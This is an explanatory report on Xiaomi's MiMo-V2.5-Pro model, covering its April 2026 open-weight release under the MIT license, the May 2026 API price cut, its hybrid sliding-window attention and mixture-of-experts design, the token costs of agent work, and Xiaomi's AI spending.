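# Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro: the April 2026 open-weight release and the May 2026 API price cut

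## What Xiaomi released, what it made cheaper, and the terms needed to follow both

MiMo-V2.5-Pro is a large language model from Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones, home appliances and electric cars. Xiaomi built it mainly for programming and other long tasks that a model carries out with little human help. It has 1.02 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model turns input into output. A smaller companion, MiMo-V2.5, has 310 billion parameters and also accepts images, video and sound. In April 2026 Xiaomi published the parameters of both models for anyone to download. Four weeks later it cut its prices for using them on its own servers by up to 99%.

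### The dates

Xiaomi first opened the two models to public testing through its API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to Xiaomi's servers and receive the model's answer. Xiaomi's *Model Release* (2026), a running log of launches, lists the date as 23 April, but *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, a product page from Doubleword, another company that hosts the model, lists it as 22 April. Time zones probably explain the difference. Xiaomi set a cut-off of 22:00 Beijing time on 22 April for a bonus to existing subscribers, so the launch seems to have come around midnight in Beijing, when it was still 22 April in Europe and America.

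The download followed on Tuesday 28 April under the MIT license, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*. The price cut took effect at 0:00 Beijing time on 27 May. Caixin's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026) dates the announcement to the same day, but Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026) cites a count taken at 16:08 on 26 May and refers to midnight as still ahead, which puts the announcement on the evening of 26 May.

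Xiaomi hosted the V2.5 models for about six months. It released a successor family, MiMo-V2.6, on 22 September and withdrew the V2.5 models from its API on 21 October, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *小米MiMo-V2.5-Pro模型今日下线，替换为V2.6-Pro后将支持多模态理解* (2026).

| Date (Beijing time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 April 2026 | Public testing of MiMo-V2.5-Pro and MiMo-V2.5 begins |
| 28 April 2026 | Xiaomi publishes the weights of both models under the MIT license |
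| 26 May 2026, evening | Xiaomi announces the price cut |
| 27 May 2026, 0:00 | The new prices take effect |
| 22 September 2026 | Xiaomi releases MiMo-V2.6 |
| 14 October 2026 | Xiaomi starts sending requests for V2.5 models to their V2.6 successors |
| 21 October 2026, 10:00 | The V2.5 model names stop working on Xiaomi's API |

### How a language model answers a request

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. It uses the tokens in the input to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. For both V2.5 models it is 1 million tokens, enough for several long novels or a fairly large codebase.

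Inside the model, the text passes through a stack of layers, 70 of them in MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Each layer has an attention step, in which a token draws information from the tokens before it. The layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. For token number $t$, it compares the query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of each token $i$ up to and including $t$, turns the results into weights $a_{t,i}$ that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

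$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i$$

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows and can be stored and reused. *SpaceMoE* (2026), a paper on running such models over space networks, describes the usual procedure, in which the layer computes a key and a value for the new token, appends them to the stored ones, and computes the attention result from the whole store. This store is the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to process the entire text again for each new token.

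The cache takes up a lot of memory. The model card, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, lists eight sets of keys and values per layer, with 192 numbers in each key and 128 in each value, or 2,560 numbers per token in each layer. If all 70 layers kept every token, a text of 100,000 tokens would need a cache of about 18 billion numbers, and a server handles many such texts at once. MiMo-V2.5-Pro needs about a seventh of that for long texts because 60 of its layers keep only the last 128 tokens.

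A model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the input, which it can do for many tokens in parallel, and fills the KV cache as it goes. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time, and for each token the processors must fetch model parameters and the KV cache from memory. *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (Xiaomi MiMo Team, 2026) explains that prefill is therefore limited mostly by how fast the hardware can calculate, and decode by how fast it can read memory. With long texts, the cache can grow far larger than the model itself, so shrinking the cache makes decode cheaper almost in proportion.

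### Mixture-of-experts

MiMo-V2.5-Pro has a trillion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts (MoE) design uses only some of them for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed. In 69 of its 70 layers, the attention step is followed by a bank of 384 parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small router in each of these layers scores the experts for each token, and only the eight with the highest scores process it. The selection can differ from token to token and is made separately in each layer. Despite their name, the experts need not specialise in subjects a person would recognise, such as law or chemistry, because their division of labour develops during training.

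Active parameters are the ones the model uses to process a given token. MiMo-V2.5-Pro has 42 billion of them, about 4% of its 1.02 trillion total. That share is higher than the 2% of experts used in each layer (eight of 384) because some parts of the model are used for every token. Based on the dimensions on the model card, and assuming the usual three weight matrices per expert, each expert has roughly 38 million parameters, and all the experts across the 69 layers have about 1 trillion. The eight experts used per layer account for about 21 billion active parameters. Most of the other 21 billion are in the attention steps.

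The MoE design reduces calculation, but the whole model must still be in memory because any expert may be needed for the next token. Xiaomi stores most of the parameters at one byte each, so the model takes up about a terabyte. *XiaomiMiMo/MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, a setup guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, specifies eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre processors. An MoE model of this size suits an operator who can keep such a machine busy with requests from many users at once.

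### Agents and the cost of repeated text

An agent is a language model that works through repeated tool calls. In each call, the model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and continues from the result. The harness is the software around the model that carries out those actions and supplies the tools, memory and instructions. OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses, and both can use MiMo-V2.5-Pro as their model. Xiaomi says that with a suitable harness, the model can sustain tasks that take more than a thousand tool calls.

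*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) divides this kind of work into sessions, requests and steps. A session is the whole interaction, in which the user makes one or more requests, such as to repair a failing test. The agent handles each request in a series of steps. In each step, the model runs once and either calls tools or gives its final answer. If it calls tools, the harness appends the results to the history and starts the next step.

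Every step sends that history to the model again. The model retains nothing between calls, so the input must contain everything that has happened so far. In its API documentation, Xiaomi even advises developers to include all of the model's earlier reasoning when they send back the result of a tool call.

Suppose the history grows by 2,000 tokens a step. The first step sends 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and the hundredth 200,000. Together, the hundred steps send 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million input tokens, of which only 200,000 are new. The other 98% is text the model has already processed. The total grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the session to 200 steps would quadruple the total to about 40 million tokens.

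These numbers are realistic. Zhu and colleagues collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in their daily work. When the history grew between steps, it grew by an average of about 1,700 tokens in Claude Code and 1,800 in Codex. The median step had about 119,000 tokens of history, 875 new tokens of input and 214 tokens of output. *CacheWise* (2026), another study of coding agents, finds that without reuse between turns, the agents' ratio of input to output would be about 21 times that of chatbot traffic.

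A server can keep the KV cache after one step and reuse it in the next. If it still has the cache for the earlier part of the history, it loads that and runs prefill only on the new text, which is called a cache hit. If the server has discarded the cache to make room, or the harness has changed something early in the history, the server must recompute the affected text, which is called a cache miss. Providers charge much less for hits. *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, by the company behind the agent Manus, lists one Claude Sonnet model at $0.30 per million tokens for cached input and $3 for uncached input.

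In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache. Most of the misses came after the user had paused to read, think or type for long enough that the server dropped the stored history. Xiaomi's engineers report similar hit rates on their own servers, averaging 93% with well-built harnesses and reaching 95% or more for the heaviest users. Because the two sets of figures come from different models and different companies' servers, their agreement is decent evidence that high hit rates are typical of agent work.

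Zhu and colleagues estimate that, at list prices, cached input also made up 59.5% of the cost of their sessions, even at roughly a tenth of the price of fresh input. Output accounted for 11.2%. The price of cached input can therefore matter more to someone running agents than the price of fresh input or output. Xiaomi's 99% cut in May applies to cached input, while fresh input and output became cheaper by smaller margins. A small KV cache makes such a cut easier to offer, because the operator can keep more users' histories in the same amount of storage and keep them for longer.

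### Open weights, the MIT license and the API

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and a model has open weights when anyone can download and run them. For MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Xiaomi published the weights, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the model card. It also published a base version, which is the model before the training that turned it into an assistant and agent. Xiaomi calls the release open source, but "open weights" is more exact because the files do not include the 27 trillion tokens of training text. Without that text, outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check what it was trained on, though they can run and alter it.

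The MIT license is a permissive software license that lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the licensed work, provided that copies keep the copyright notice and the license text. It comes without any warranty. Xiaomi says that under it, companies may run the V2.5 models commercially and train them further without asking for permission.

Someone who downloads the weights pays Xiaomi nothing but has to own or rent machines, which cost the same whether or not requests are coming in. In return, their text stays on hardware they choose, and the model changes only when they change it. An API customer needs no hardware and pays per token, at separate rates for cached input, fresh input and output. Xiaomi also sells a monthly subscription, the Token Plan, with a usage quota. Users can also buy access from a third company such as Doubleword, which has downloaded the weights and set its own prices.

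The May price cut applied only to Xiaomi's own API service, since the weights had already been free for a month. The October shutdown also applied only to that service and did not affect copies of V2.5-Pro that people had downloaded. Under the schedule in Xiaomi's *Model Deprecation* (2026), requests for V2.5-Pro went to V2.6-Pro from 14 October and returned an error from 21 October. TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026) confirmed the switch on the day it happened.

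## 2025 to March 2026: how a phone maker came to build large language models

Xiaomi released its first large language model, MiMo-7B, in April 2025, a year before MiMo-V2.5-Pro. It had 7 billion parameters, few enough to run on one graphics card. Ngo (2025), in *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi*, credits it to Core, Xiaomi's AI task force. Core trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. labindex, a directory of AI laboratories, places it above OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and code. This was a good result for its size, though o1-mini was also a small model and already seven months old.

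Xiaomi released the weights of its MiMo models openly from the start. *小米 mimo*, Product Hunt's listing for the model family, lists everything from MiMo-7B to the later V2-Flash as MIT-licensed.

### Luo Fuli

The head of the MiMo team, Luo Fuli, came from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that was Xiaomi's closest point of comparison throughout 2026. According to Pandaily's *Ex-DeepSeek Core Developer Luo Fuli Joins Xiaomi to Lead MiMo Team*, she studied computer science at Beijing Normal University and computational linguistics at Peking University, then worked on language models at Alibaba's research academy. She joined DeepSeek in 2022 and helped develop its DeepSeek-V2 model.

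Luo Fuli's move to Xiaomi took about a year to become official. Chinese media reported in late 2024 that Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, had recruited her while the company was building a cluster of 10,000 graphics processors. Reports of her pay vary. Pandaily mentions tens of millions of yuan, while The Standard's *AI prodigy Luo Fuli joins Xiaomis large model team* gives a rumoured 10 million yuan a year. In October 2025 her name appeared on a Xiaomi paper as an "independent researcher", and many observers guessed that she was waiting out a non-compete clause. She confirmed the job on 12 November 2025 but did not say when she had started, so it is hard to tell how much she contributed to Xiaomi's next model, which came out five weeks later.

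### V2-Flash with open weights, V2-Pro without

That model was MiMo-V2-Flash, which Luo presented at a Xiaomi partner conference in December 2025, in her first public appearance for the company. It was a mixture-of-experts model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, making it more than 40 times the size of MiMo-7B. Xiaomi again published the weights under the MIT license.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a Xiaomi model that matched DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, two of the leading open-weight models of the time, on most reasoning tests. It had about half as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3.2 and a third as many as Kimi-K2. Xiaomi measured a score of 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, and claimed this was the highest among open models. The report also introduced the attention design and training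 method that V2.5-Pro later used.

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Pro on 18 March 2026, after an anonymous trial as "Hunter Alpha" on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. It had over a trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and a context window of 1 million tokens. This time Xiaomi did not release the weights, so developers could use the model only through the API, at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Both prices doubled for inputs above 256,000 tokens.

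The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines the results of many tests into a single index. In its *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026), dated 20 March, V2-Pro scored 49 and V2-Flash 41. V2-Pro ranked tenth overall. Among its Chinese rivals, it came behind GLM-5 (50) and ahead of Kimi K2.5 (47) and Qwen3.5 (45).

Xiaomi wrote in its launch announcement that in hands-on use V2-Pro had surpassed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was approaching the larger Claude Opus 4.6. In Artificial Analysis' test of realistic office work, however, V2-Pro had a rating of 1426 and Sonnet 4.6 had 1633. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means V2-Pro would win a little under one comparison in four. V2-Pro was much cheaper to run than Opus 4.6, though. Running the whole index cost Artificial Analysis $348 with V2-Pro and $2,486 with Opus 4.6.

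| Model | Release | Parameters (total / active) | Weights | Standing at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | April 2025 | 7 billion / all | Open, MIT license | Above OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and code |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | December 2025 | 309 billion / 15 billion | Open, MIT license | 41 on the Artificial Analysis index (March 2026) |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | March 2026 | Over 1 trillion / 42 billion | Not released | 49 on the same index, tenth overall |

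The two models released in April 2026 are close in size to V2-Pro and V2-Flash. V2.5 has the same number of active parameters as V2-Flash, and V2.5-Pro has the same number as V2-Pro, so Xiaomi did not improve its flagship between March and April by making it bigger.

### How Luo says the team works

Luo described her methods in a three-and-a-half-hour podcast interview, which traeai's *对罗福莉3.5小时访谈* (2026) dates to 24 April 2026, the day after the V2.5 models opened for testing. The Standard reported that she put the team at 100 people and called its structure ultra-flat. According to *Agent Frameworks Unlock 10x Research Speed*, a third-party summary of the interview and a weaker source, the team has no job titles, sub-teams or strict deadlines, and only 20 to 40 people work on the core model. It also says that Luo hires many students and interns and cares more about their potential than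 their experience. Lei has likewise boasted that the team's average age is 25.

During the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026, Luo began using OpenClaw, an open-source harness for general-purpose agents. She was impressed enough to set everyone on the team a daily target of at least 100 rounds of dialogue with it. Tech Buzz China (2026) describes this as a requirement, but according to the summary she never enforced it.

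She claims that the team now produces in three to four weeks the research that used to take about 40. That would be a speed-up of at least ten times, but her claim is the only evidence for it, and she did not define what counts as research output. By the time of the interview, the team had used OpenClaw for little more than two months, enough for two or three such periods at most. Agents also do little to shorten the long training runs that a model of this size needs, so writing code and analysing experiments ten times faster would not necessarily mean finishing models ten times faster. The release dates are consistent with some acceleration, since V2-Pro came about three months after V2-Flash and V2.5-Pro came five weeks after V2-Pro.

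Luo also said that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) might arrive within two years. Luo put progress towards it at about 20% at the time and expected it to reach 60 to 70% by the end of 2026.

### The 60 billion yuan plan

Lei announced on 19 March 2026, the day after the V2-Pro launch, that Xiaomi would invest at least 60 billion yuan ($8.70 billion in Park and Baptista's report for Reuters) in AI over the next three years. He was speaking at the launch of a new version of Xiaomi's SU7 electric car and, as RTHK (2026) noted, did not specify how the money would be spent.

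Xiaomi planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan on research and development in 2026, including more than 16 billion on AI and "embodied intelligence", which mostly means robots, according to Dolphin Research's *Xiaomi (Trans)* (2026), a transcript of the company's 24 March call with investors. TechNode's *Xiaomi CEO Lei Jun announces launch of AI talent recruitment programme* (2026) reports that the 16 billion covers both research and capital spending, which would include servers. The hiring programme that Lei announced alongside it also covered AI for phones and cars. So the 60 billion is a budget for AI across the whole company, and MiMo's share is undisclosed. If the three years are 2026 to 2028, about 44 billion remains for the last two, or 22 billion a year.

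The plan averages 20 billion yuan a year. Xiaomi's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* reports revenue of 457.3 billion yuan, an adjusted net profit of 39.2 billion and research and development expenses of 33.1 billion. The 20 billion is about 4% of that revenue, but half of the profit and 60% of the research and development spending, which includes cars and chips. Xiaomi can afford that in a year like 2025, but 2025 was a record year and 2026 has been much worse.

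| Billion yuan | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 457.3 | 99.1 | 108.9 | 107.2 |
| Adjusted net profit | 39.2 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Research and development | 33.1 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Gross margin on phones | 10.9% | 10.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Operating profit or loss on cars, AI and other new businesses | 0.9 | −3.1 | −2.6 | −3.4 |

The figures for the first two quarters come from Xiaomi's *Results Announcement for the Three Months Ended March 31, 2026* and *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. The third-quarter profit, margin and loss come from etnet's *小米*, and the research spending comes from 聯合新聞網's *小米Q3失色獲利減近七成 受成本提高、擴大AI布局等衝擊利潤下滑*.

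Expensive memory chips account for much of the fall in profit, but AI has played a growing part. Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, said in November that the loss on cars, AI and new businesses had widened mainly because the company was spending much more on AI.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether Xiaomi is keeping to the plan. In November its chief financial officer, Lin Shiwei, said the 16 billion yuan for 2026 was on schedule. Dolphin Research's *Xiaomi Corp (Trans)* (2026), which covers the August call, puts AI at nearly 30% of the 18.2 billion yuan that Xiaomi spent on research in the first half. That is roughly 5.4 billion yuan, or a third of the year's target. Capital spending on AI is additional, but Xiaomi reports it together with spending on cars. Someone on the call asked how much of the 16 billion had been spent so far, but the transcript contains no figure in reply.

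Xiaomi's total research spending reached 27.4 billion yuan in nine months. To pass 40 billion, the company would have to spend more than 12.6 billion in the final quarter, far more than in any recent quarter. It may be behind, but more likely the 40 billion also includes capital spending, as the 16 billion does.

### What Xiaomi wants a model for

Xiaomi's corporate strategy, "Human × Car × Home", aims to make a person's phone, car and household devices work as a single system. At the end of 2025 the company counted 754 million monthly users of its phones and tablets and 1.08 billion connected home devices, and it had delivered 411,000 cars that year. Users mostly operate these devices one app at a time, but an agent could carry out a request made in ordinary language across all of them.

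The first such product was miclaw, a phone agent running on MiMo, which Xiaomi opened to invited testers in March 2026. With the user's permission, it can open apps, choose system tools and send commands to other devices. Xiaomi extended the test to PCs and home control screens in April. In August it put MiMo into the voice assistant of HyperOS 4, its new operating system. By then it had also released Miloco 2.0, an open-source system for running a home with MiMo. On the August call, management described the language model as the bottom layer, with phones, homes, cars and robots built on top.

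Xiaomi doesn't strictly need to train its own model for any of this, since it could license one. Lei's reason for training one is control over the whole device. *Xiaomi to Invest Over USD8.7 Billion in AI During Next Three Years* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he hoped to combine the company's own chip, operating system and AI model in one product during 2026. A supplier could change its model's price or behaviour, or withdraw it, while Xiaomi's phones still depended on it.

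This argument applies less well to V2.5-Pro than to the family as a whole, because V2.5-Pro is a huge text-only model for programming, while a phone agent needs to be quick and to see the screen. Xiaomi seems to think the underlying skills carry over. An agent has to plan, call tools and recover from errors whether it is repairing software or arranging a trip. The V2-Pro announcement describes the model's progress as "an important generalization leap from Coding to Claw", where Claw stands for general agents such as OpenClaw.

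Xiaomi also wants developers as customers because, according to Park and Baptista, competition had pushed down the price of chatbots in China and agents use far more tokens than chatbots. The Decoder's *Xiaomi launches three MiMo AI models to power agents robots and voice* describes the March launches as an attempt to build a complete platform for agents. Much of the early traffic brought in little money. In May, according to Caixin, Lin said that paying subscribers accounted for 30% of Xiaomi's API use and that more than half of those subscribers were abroad.

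### Why give the weights away?

Xiaomi has said little about why it releases its models' weights. The V2-Flash report says Xiaomi released the weights to encourage open research and collaboration. On the August call, management gave a more commercial reason, attributing MiMo-V2.5's popularity on OpenRouter partly to its open weights, abilities and low price.

Xiaomi did not explain in the V2-Pro announcement why it kept the model's weights closed. It released the weights of the successor six weeks later, so V2-Pro may have been an interim version. Competition also gave Xiaomi a reason to release weights. DeepSeek and the makers of Kimi were already publishing strong models, and a developer who can download one of those has little reason to depend on a closed model of similar quality.

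Xiaomi also risks less by releasing open weights than a company that depends on selling tokens. In the second quarter of 2026, it reported MiMo revenue within "other related businesses", a line that totaled 1.0 billion yuan, less than 1% of company revenue. Losing some API customers would barely affect that total, and Xiaomi's phones and cars may benefit if open weights attract developers who improve the tools around MiMo.

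Phones earned a gross margin of 8.5% that quarter, before research, marketing and administration, which left little to subsidise a free model. The "other" lines for the first half add up to 1.9 billion yuan, and much of that came from servicing cars. Even if all of it had come from MiMo, it would have covered only about a third of the 5.4 billion yuan spent on AI research. Management also said MiMo's first revenue had pulled down the gross margin of the cars and AI segment, which means MiMo earned a lower margin than the rest of the segment.

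Open weights make it harder to close that gap. Under the MIT license, another company can host V2.5-Pro and keep all the income, and a rival phone maker can put the model into its own devices. Xiaomi's advantage then has to come from how well it connects MiMo to its own products, which competitors do not get with the weights. That will take years to judge, and investors disagree about it. In November, etnet reported that Bank of America thought extending the model from phones to cars could help Xiaomi earn money from it later, while an analyst at SinoPac Securities advised cautious investors to wait for profits to turn around. Xiaomi's management said in August that making money from MiMo was not a near-term priority and that it would not cut research spending.

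## December 2025: the attention and multi-token design the model inherits

MiMo-V2.5-Pro takes its attention layers and its method of generating several tokens at once from MiMo-V2-Flash, which Xiaomi released in December 2025. Both features reduce the time processors spend fetching data from memory during decode. The attention design makes the KV cache smaller, and the multi-token design generates more tokens each time the cache is read. V2.5-Pro is more than three times as large as V2-Flash, but Xiaomi changed these two features little, so most of the published evidence for them comes from V2-Flash and from a smaller model that Xiaomi trained to compare designs.

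### Sliding and global layers

In a global attention layer, a token can draw on every earlier token in the text, but in a sliding window attention (SWA) layer, only on the most recent 128, roughly a paragraph. V2.5-Pro has 10 global layers and 60 sliding ones. The first and last layers are global, and the other eight global layers are spread through the stack, with six or seven sliding layers between one global layer and the next.

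This saves a lot of computation on long texts. For the 100,000th token, a global layer compares the token's query with 100,000 keys, while a sliding layer compares it with 128. All 70 layers together make 10 × 100,000 + 60 × 128, or about 1 million, comparisons for that token. If every layer were global, they would make 7 million.

Sliding layers can pass information further than 128 tokens, because each token draws on neighbours that have already drawn on their own neighbours in the layer below. Seven sliding layers in a row could reach back about 900 tokens this way. Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, doubt that models use this full theoretical reach. They trained a 24-layer model with 128-token windows in every layer, and it recalled facts from long texts poorly. V2.5-Pro therefore depends on its 10 global layers for information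 from much earlier in the text.

| | MiMo-V2-Flash | MiMo-V2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 70 |
| Sliding-window layers | 39 | 60 |
| Global layers | 9 | 10 |
| Window (tokens) | 128 | 128 |
| Numbers representing each token between layers | 4,096 | 6,144 |
| Query heads per layer | 64 | 128 |
| Key-value heads per sliding layer | 8 | 8 |
| Key-value heads per global layer | 4 | 8 |
| Experts per MoE layer | 256 | 384 |
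| Experts used per token | 8 | 8 |

Xiaomi describes V2-Flash as having five sliding-window layers for each global one, but the true ratio is a little lower because the first layer is also global. In V2.5-Pro the ratio is exactly 6:1.

The heads in the table are copies of the attention calculation that run in parallel within a layer, each with its own queries. In V2.5-Pro, 128 query heads share eight sets of keys and values, 16 heads to a set. This sharing alone makes the cache 16 times smaller than if every head had its own set.

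The first layer of both models also has one dense network instead of experts. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, this keeps early training stable. In V2.5-Pro, the dense network is 16,384 units wide and each expert is 2,048, so the dense network does as much calculation per token as eight experts.

### The attention sink

An ordinary attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the head mixes something into its result even when none of the tokens within reach is useful. This is likely to happen often with only 128 tokens to choose from.

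Xiaomi's remedy is a learned number $s$ for each head, called the attention sink bias. It enters the step in which the head turns its query-key scores $z_{t,i}$ into the weights $a_{t,i}$:

$$z_{t,i} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{192}}, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(z_{t,i})}{\exp(s) + \sum_{j} \exp(z_{t,j})}$$

This is softmax, the standard formula for attention weights, with an added term, $\exp(s)$. The added term makes the weights sum to less than 1, and the remainder goes to no token.

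Suppose that $s$ is 7 and all 128 tokens in the window have a score of 0 because none of them matches the query. Under plain softmax, the weights would add up to 1, and the head would return the average of all 128 values. With the sink, the weights add up to only about 0.10, so the head contributes very little. If one of the tokens instead scores 10, it gets a weight of 0.95, and the sink hardly matters.

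The formula comes from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. DeepSeek uses it too, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same effect, in which a head's total weight can fall close to 0. V2.5-Pro has sinks only in its sliding layers, which adds a negligible 60 × 128, or 7,680, parameters to a trillion-parameter model. Researchers are still studying why sinks help as much as they do, and Xiaomi justifies using them by experiment.

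### The test on a 32-billion-parameter model

For that experiment, Xiaomi trained four versions of a dense model with 32 billion parameters. One had only global layers. The other three mixed sliding and global layers, with a 128-token window and no sink, a 128-token window and a sink, or a 512-token window and a sink.

Xiaomi trained each version on 250 billion tokens in sequences of 8,192, then on another 40 billion in sequences of 32,768. It then fine-tuned the models on long texts and on worked examples of reasoning. It ran the general tests before the training on longer sequences, and ran the long-text tests afterwards.

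| Test | All global | Window 128, no sink | Window 128, sink | Window 512, sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.3 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 54.7 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 54.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.2 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 37.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.5 | 8.9 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| GSM-Infinite (mathematics in long texts) | 12.3 | – | 17.3 | 17.2 |
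| NoLiMa (finding facts worded differently from the question) | 49.7 | – | 51.2 | 38.5 |
| RULER-32k (retrieval from 32,000 tokens) | 89.4 | – | 89.4 | 84.7 |
| MRCR (telling similar passages apart in a long conversation) | 32.5 | – | 34.4 | 19.6 |

The version with a 128-token window and no sink scored 2.4 points lower on MMLU than the all-global version. Adding a sink raised its score to a point above the all-global version. The sink made no difference on GSM8K, where both 128-token versions beat the all-global one.

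The 512-token window did about as well as the 128-token window on the general tests but much worse on three of the four long-text tests. On MRCR it scored 19.6, against 34.4 for the smaller window. After the reasoning fine-tuning, Xiaomi compared only the all-global version and the 128-token version with a sink. Across tests of mathematics, programming and science, the all-global version averaged 42.4 and the 128-token version averaged 46.3.

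Surprisingly, a model does better on long texts when most of its layers attend to less of the text. Xiaomi's explanation is that a small window may keep the model from learning accidental patterns in its training text, and may also force a clearer division of labour, with the sliding layers handling local context and the global layers handling everything distant. With a 512-token window, the sliding layers can do some of the long-range work, so the global layers get less training in it.

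Xiaomi calls this a hypothesis and warns that the results come from one particular model size, dataset and training procedure. The test model used about as many parameters per token as V2.5-Pro, which uses 42 billion, but it trained on about 1% as much text. Its training sequences were at most 32,768 tokens long, while V2.5-Pro accepts 1 million.

The all-global version had no sink, so some of the hybrid's lead could be due to the sink rather than the window. Xiaomi gives no long-text scores for the hybrid without a sink. It also reports no repeat runs, so the one-point differences could be chance, though the gaps of 13 and 15 points between the two windows on NoLiMa and MRCR are probably too large for that. The case for 128 tokens over 512 is therefore stronger than the case for hybrid attention over global attention. Xiaomi only needed the hybrid to match global attention, since the hybrid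 takes far fewer resources to run.

### What other groups found about short windows

Cabannes and colleagues, who worked mainly at Meta, had reported a similar result in September 2025. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models that alternated sliding-window layers with recurrent layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of all earlier text. They tried windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens. The 128-token window had the best average recall on long texts, 16 points above the 2,048-token window. In texts of 131,000 tokens, models with short windows found about 30% of the facts in the simplest test, while the model with the longest window found almost none.

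To find out why, they trained more models, switching the window at random between 128 and 2,048 tokens for most of the training, and tested them with a window of 2,048. These models recalled distant facts about as well as the one whose window was always short. A long window therefore harms recall during training, when the model learns to rely on the window and neglects the layers with longer memory, rather than during use. This is good evidence for Xiaomi's idea of a division of labour. Cabannes and colleagues also found that larger windows hurt recall in models that mix sliding and global layers, as Xiaomi's do.

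In their experiments, however, the 128-token window gave the lowest average on short tasks, 39.8 compared with 40.5 to 40.9 for the longer windows. Xiaomi saw no such loss with a sink, possibly because a global layer can look up the exact text outside the window, while a recurrent layer has only a summary of it.

In a more recent study, *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained models with 376 million to 3 billion parameters on short texts, then trained them further on texts of 32,000 tokens. After the first stage, models with short windows did best on texts longer than any they had seen. But keeping the window at 128 tokens limited their improvement in the second stage. The additional training mostly changed the sliding-window layers, which could not use the longer texts, and the models improved much more at short range than at long range. Widening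 the window to 2,048 tokens for the second stage gave the best results at the two model sizes where they compared windows.

This is compatible with Xiaomi's test, in which the 512-token version had the wider window from the start. But it suggests training with a short window first and widening it later, an option that Xiaomi's published comparison leaves out. Liu and colleagues' models are far smaller than V2.5-Pro, so the benefit may not carry over. V2-Flash, which kept its 128-token window throughout, still retrieved nearly all the facts hidden in texts of 256,000 tokens, though this is one of the easier long-text tests.

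### How much memory the cache needs

Each layer stores 8 × (192 + 128) = 2,560 numbers per token, so the 10 global layers store 25,600. At the full context of 1,048,576 tokens, that comes to 26.8 billion numbers, or about 27 GB at one byte each. If all 70 layers were global, the cache would take up about 188 GB.

The sliding layers add about 20 million numbers (60 × 128 × 2,560), a total that stops growing once the text reaches 128 tokens.

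| Length of text (tokens) | Cache if all 70 layers were global | Cache in V2.5-Pro | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 23 MB | 23 MB | none |
| 1,000 | 179 MB | 45 MB | 4.0 times |
| 10,000 | 1.8 GB | 0.28 GB | 6.5 times |
| 100,000 | 17.9 GB | 2.6 GB | 6.9 times |
| 1,048,576 | 188 GB | 27 GB | 7.0 times |

These sizes assume the server stores each number in one byte, and they double if it uses two. They also assume the software discards old entries in the sliding layers, which Xiaomi's servers did only after its engineers rebuilt their cache system.

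For short inputs the memory saving hardly matters, even where the ratio looks good. At 1,000 tokens the design saves 134 MB per request on a machine that already holds about a terabyte of parameters. Most of the work at that length is the same with either kind of attention, and *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* calls the gains for short sequences "marginal". The design helps far more with long inputs, such as a coding agent's 100,000 tokens of history.

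Very long inputs still take a lot of computation, because the work in the global layers grows with the length of the text. Xiaomi measured how fast V2.5 models read new input in blocks of 16,000 tokens. With a million tokens already in the cache, the models read at about 12% of their speed with an almost empty cache.

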